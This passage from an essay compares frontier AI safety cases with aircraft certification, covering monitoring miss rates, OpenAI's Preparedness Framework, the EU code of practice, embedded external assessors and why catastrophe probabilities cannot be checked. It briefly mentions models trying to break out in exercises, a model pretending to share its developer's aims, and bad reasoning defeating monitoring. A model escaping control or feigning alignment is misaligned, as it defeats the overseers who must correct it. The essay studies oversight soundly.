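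An assessor would also want to know how often the monitoring misses something, and one detected incident is little evidence of that. As with the fog detector, supporting a claim that it misses at most 5% would require 59 independent escapes, all detected. OpenAI could collect them faster through its exercises in which strong models try to break out, although deliberate attempts may differ from those that arise in training. OpenAI also cannot multiply the failure probabilities of its four layers without evidence that they fail independently. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model's invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, so one piece of bad reasoning might defeat both the training and the monitoring.

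*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique from March 2026, finds that AI alignment researchers have misunderstood parts of what safety cases are for. Its worked example starts from two hazardous events, a model helping with weapons of mass destruction and a model only pretending to share its developer's aims, and pairs the safety case with a risk assessment. An applicant for aircraft certification also identifies hazards before collecting evidence.

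The bigger difference from aviation is who makes the decision.

| Document | What sets the limit | Probability | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA guidance for large aeroplanes | Severity of each failure condition | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | The FAA, before the aircraft enters service |
| *Preparedness Framework* | Capability thresholds and "sufficiently minimized" risk | none required | OpenAI's leadership |
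| EU code of practice | The company's own acceptance criteria | optional as a number | The company, with later enforcement by the EU's AI Office |

At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outsiders have a growing role. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They can do much of an independent assessor's work, but they don't have a certifier's legal power to refuse approval.

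OpenAI supports two Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. It has also proposed that all leading developers show that their safeguards work before they cross agreed limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal leaves open the first threshold and what would count as passing.

### A probability nobody can check

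There is a strong case that any guarantee about what a frontier model will cause in the world must be probabilistic, because its proof would depend on a world model that has some probability of being wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues build this uncertainty into their definition of a guarantee. The main exception is a claim about software around the model, such as a container, for which a proof can be exact within the software's boundary.

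Even if guarantees for frontier AI must be probabilistic, a developer can't always find the probability. It can often estimate how likely frequent, mild failures are by sampling real conversations, but it can't find the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is 1% or one in a million. After five years without one, the regulator should still be only 51% sure of the lower figure, even though the two figures differ by a factor of 10,000.

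No test can show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for an airliner either, so this standard would have grounded every airliner if aircraft authorities relied on that number alone. They also have strict rules for development, decades of incident reports, and components whose physics engineers understand, and they can refuse certification. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration, which suggests that frontier AI doesn't yet have equivalents for most of these.

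For now, regulators have good reason to treat a risk estimate that nobody can check differently depending on how the developer wants to use it. An estimate of one in a million shouldn't be enough to permit a deployment that could kill thousands of people, because nobody could tell if it were wrong by a factor of 10,000. An estimate of one in ten, made by the same methods, may be enough to stop the deployment. Developers can also use these estimates to choose between safeguards, since a comparison can be right even when both figures are too low.
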